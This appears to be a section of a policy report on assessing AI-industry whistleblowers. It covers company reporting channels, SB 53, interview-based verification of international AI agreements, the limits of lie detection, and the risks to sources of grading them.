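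Some companies had made similar promises before the law required them. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and that no non-disparagement clause would prevent them from raising safety concerns. As with safety frameworks, a grader should check which version of the policy applied when the insider spoke up.

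An internal complaint leaves a dated record that a grader can use later. Suppose an employee reported a skipped test in March, and the company replied in April that it was looking into it. The company couldn't credibly say in June that it had never heard of the problem. If the employee later got into a dispute over pay, the record would also show that the complaint came first.

But a grader shouldn't penalize insiders for not using the internal channel. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. An employee also needs only "good faith" to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the company's process and still be unprotected.

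### Interviews as a way to verify AI agreements

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would need to know what laboratories in other countries were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the activities that earlier agreements restricted, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. It therefore suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, and giving whistleblowers secure channels and strong incentives to use them.

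*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and having international inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places. It rates both ideas as highly feasible within a year. It may be feasible to set up the programmes that quickly, but persuading people to use them could take much longer, since a researcher in an authoritarian country would be risking their family's safety on a foreign promise.

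Another proposal, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), would let employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the inspectors. This would fix a common weakness in insiders' claims, which is that the people who know what happened often don't know what the company said about it. A tester who read "we ran the full test on 3 March" could tell the inspectors immediately if that was false.

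Because interviews might expose sensitive information, the paper also suggests limiting them to a narrow set of agreed questions. That would reassure companies, but interviewers couldn't follow up on strange answers and so would lose much of the benefit of meeting the source.

Lie detection is a bigger obstacle. Both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* say that better lie detection would make interviews more trustworthy, and the first notes that the technology would have to be more reliable than anything available now. When few people are lying, even a fairly good detector would flag mostly honest people. Suppose inspectors interview 1,000 employees, ten of whom are hiding a violation. A detector that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag eight liars and 99 honest employees, so only about one in 13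 of those flagged would be hiding anything. The inspectors could use the results to decide whose files to read first, but not to accuse anyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that limited protected reports and allow inspections of suspected sites based on "credible information". If inspectors interpreted that as requiring a report from a B source, a first-time whistleblower could never trigger an inspection. F2 would be a more sensible threshold, because the inspectors would check the claim themselves.

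### Risks to the people being graded

An informative description of a source's access can reveal who they are. "Member of the testing team until two months after the model's release" helps a reader, but if only one person left the team that month, the company will immediately know who it is. The grader could keep the full description in a closed file and circulate a vaguer one, such as "had direct access to test results". The grader should first count how many people the vaguer version fits, because a description that fits only three is still too precise.

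Grades could also damage careers. Most insiders would get an F, meaning untested, which the captains in Samet's study mistook for a bad mark. A company's lawyer could tell a court that the state had given the employee the last letter on the scale. Graders can reduce this risk by writing "untested" instead, as British police do, and by never sharing grades with the employer. They should also let sources see the reasons for a low grade and respond to them.

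A company may also try to influence the grade. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. If a grader lowered her letter grade because of this accusation, the company would in effect be influencing its critic's grade. Ignoring every such accusation would also be a mistake, because companies sometimes fire people for faking results. A fair rule would be to count an accusation only if it concerns the source's honesty or competence and someone independent of the company has confirmed it.

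Graders have their own interests. An auditor who sides with an insider may lose the next contract, and a testing group may lose access to the next model. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff after its 2026 incidents, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. A legal right of access, and funding from a levy on all developers, would make graders more independent. Gitau and colleagues would also extend whistleblower protection to anyone with access to a company's unreleased AI system under a written agreement. Government graders may not be neutral either, particularly if the company is an important military supplier.

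Intelligence agencies have the most practice at grading sources, but having them vet a country's own AI employees would raise serious civil liberties objections. Criticizing an employer or attending a meeting about AI risk is legal. If an agency could open a file on employees for doing so and question their friends, some would stop talking to anyone, including the regulator who needs their help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests approval by a judge appointed with the host country's consent as a safeguard for international searches. For domestic vetting, graders could keep files only on people who have chosen to come forward, and investigators would need a warrant to go further.
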